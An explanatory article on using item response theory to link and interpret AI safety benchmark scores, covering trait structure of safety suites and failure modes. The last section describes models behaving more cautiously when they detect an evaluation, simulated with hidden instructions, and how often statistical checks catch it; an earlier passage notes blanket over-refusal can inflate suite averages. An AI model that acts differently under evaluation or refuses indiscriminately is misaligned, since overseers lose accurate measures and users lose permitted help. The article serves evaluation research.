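ForecastBench subtracts the same difficulty from everyone's score on a question. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, instead estimates the difficulty of the items and the traits of the test-takers together. In a common version, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level of the trait, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and b is the item's difficulty. A model with θ = b passes half the time. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the item separates models above that level from those below it. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2.

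The prediction depends only on the difference between θ and b, so adding 1 to every θ and every b would leave it unchanged. Two tests with no models or items in common therefore have separate scales, and no amount of data will show how to convert between them.

A shared model can join the scales. Suppose that every item has a = 1 and that the items within each test are equally difficult:

1. The old test has b = 0. Model A passes 73% of its items, so A has θ = 1.
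2. Model A passes 50% of the new test, so the new test has b = 1.
3. Model B takes only the new test and passes 73% of it, so B has θ = 2.

A and B both have a published score of 73%, but B is one unit higher on the old scale and is expected to pass 88% of the old test. Shared items, or anchors, allow the same kind of comparison, starting from the difficulty of the questions. The old results fix the difficulty of the anchors, so a new model's answers to them place it on the old scale. Its answers to the other questions then show how difficult those are.

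Researchers have also used the idea outside safety tests. *An IRT forecasting model* puts forecasters and events on one scale, because a forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar statistical model to combine about 40 AI benchmarks, according to an online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

### How many traits a safety score contains

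A common scale makes sense only if the tests measure the same trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, gave eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions to 192 models. They estimated each model's trait level on each benchmark, then looked for patterns among the 134 models with complete data. A single underlying trait explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%:

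| Trait | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard counts as reversed because models score higher on it by answering benign requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise a model's average over the suite by making it refuse more of everything, since that would raise its scores on three benchmarks and lower its score on only one. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated fairly highly with contextual harm (0.65). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the data can't cleanly settle whether there are two traits or three.

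*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, analysed 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten testing safety and six testing reasoning. The method was not given these categories, but it found two main traits, safety and general reasoning.

Some of the safety tests mostly tracked reasoning. BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. Its questions require keeping track of who did what, so a weak model can fail them without being biased. WMDP had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning, because Ai2 gave models higher scores for not providing the dangerous knowledge. As models get better at reasoning, BBQ scores should therefore rise and WMDP scores should fall, even if the models' willingness to cause harm stays the same. A suite average that includes both could rise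 or fall.

The two studies don't really disagree about the number of safety traits. Ai2 notes that the traits depend on which benchmarks are included, and its own suite had many reasoning questions. It tested only models from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may show a different pattern.

Even one benchmark can measure several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, 2026) fitted models of this kind to 81 language models' results on HarmBench and predicted held-out responses. The best single-trait version had a Brier score of 0.096, and a version with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests had 0.078. Always predicting the overall pass rate of 67% would score 0.221, so the skill scores are 0.57 and 0.65. One trait captures most of what is predictable, but dropping the copyright questions from the benchmark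 could still change the overall score of a model that had not itself changed.

### Where the common scale fails

The calculation that links two tests' scales produces a number even if the tests measure different things. An evaluator could link a refusal test to a truthfulness test using the scores of a model that took both, but another model's truthfulness score would be almost useless for predicting how often it refuses. Before linking two tests, an evaluator should check that several models rank in roughly the same order on both.

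Equally strict models from different developers can also have different pass rates on the same item. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic and found a handful of HarmBench items with such differences. Most of the differences disappeared when they matched the models separately for each type of request. Items that still show a difference make poor anchors, because the link between two tests would then depend on which company's models took them.

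Item estimates are unstable when they come from too few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and analysed each half separately. The 25 AdvBench questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. The estimates may also need recalculating for new models, because they were calculated from older ones.

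Saturated tests can't measure the level of strong models, because a model that passes every item could be anywhere above the hardest one. Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four refusal tests in HELM Safety, a widely used suite, had average pass rates of 92% to 94%.

The most important failure for safety is when a model behaves differently because it detects a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this with hidden instructions that told models they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They looked for improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy items while passing hard ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this method caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was extra cautious throughout,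 because a stricter model would produce similar results.

Comparing the new θ with the same model's earlier one caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. This comparison is useful when a supposedly unchanged model suddenly looks safer, but not for a new model, which has no earlier θ, or for an update that the developer describes as an improvement, because a real improvement would shift θ in the same way. The experiments used models following instructions, and a model trained to evade detection would probably be harder to catch.
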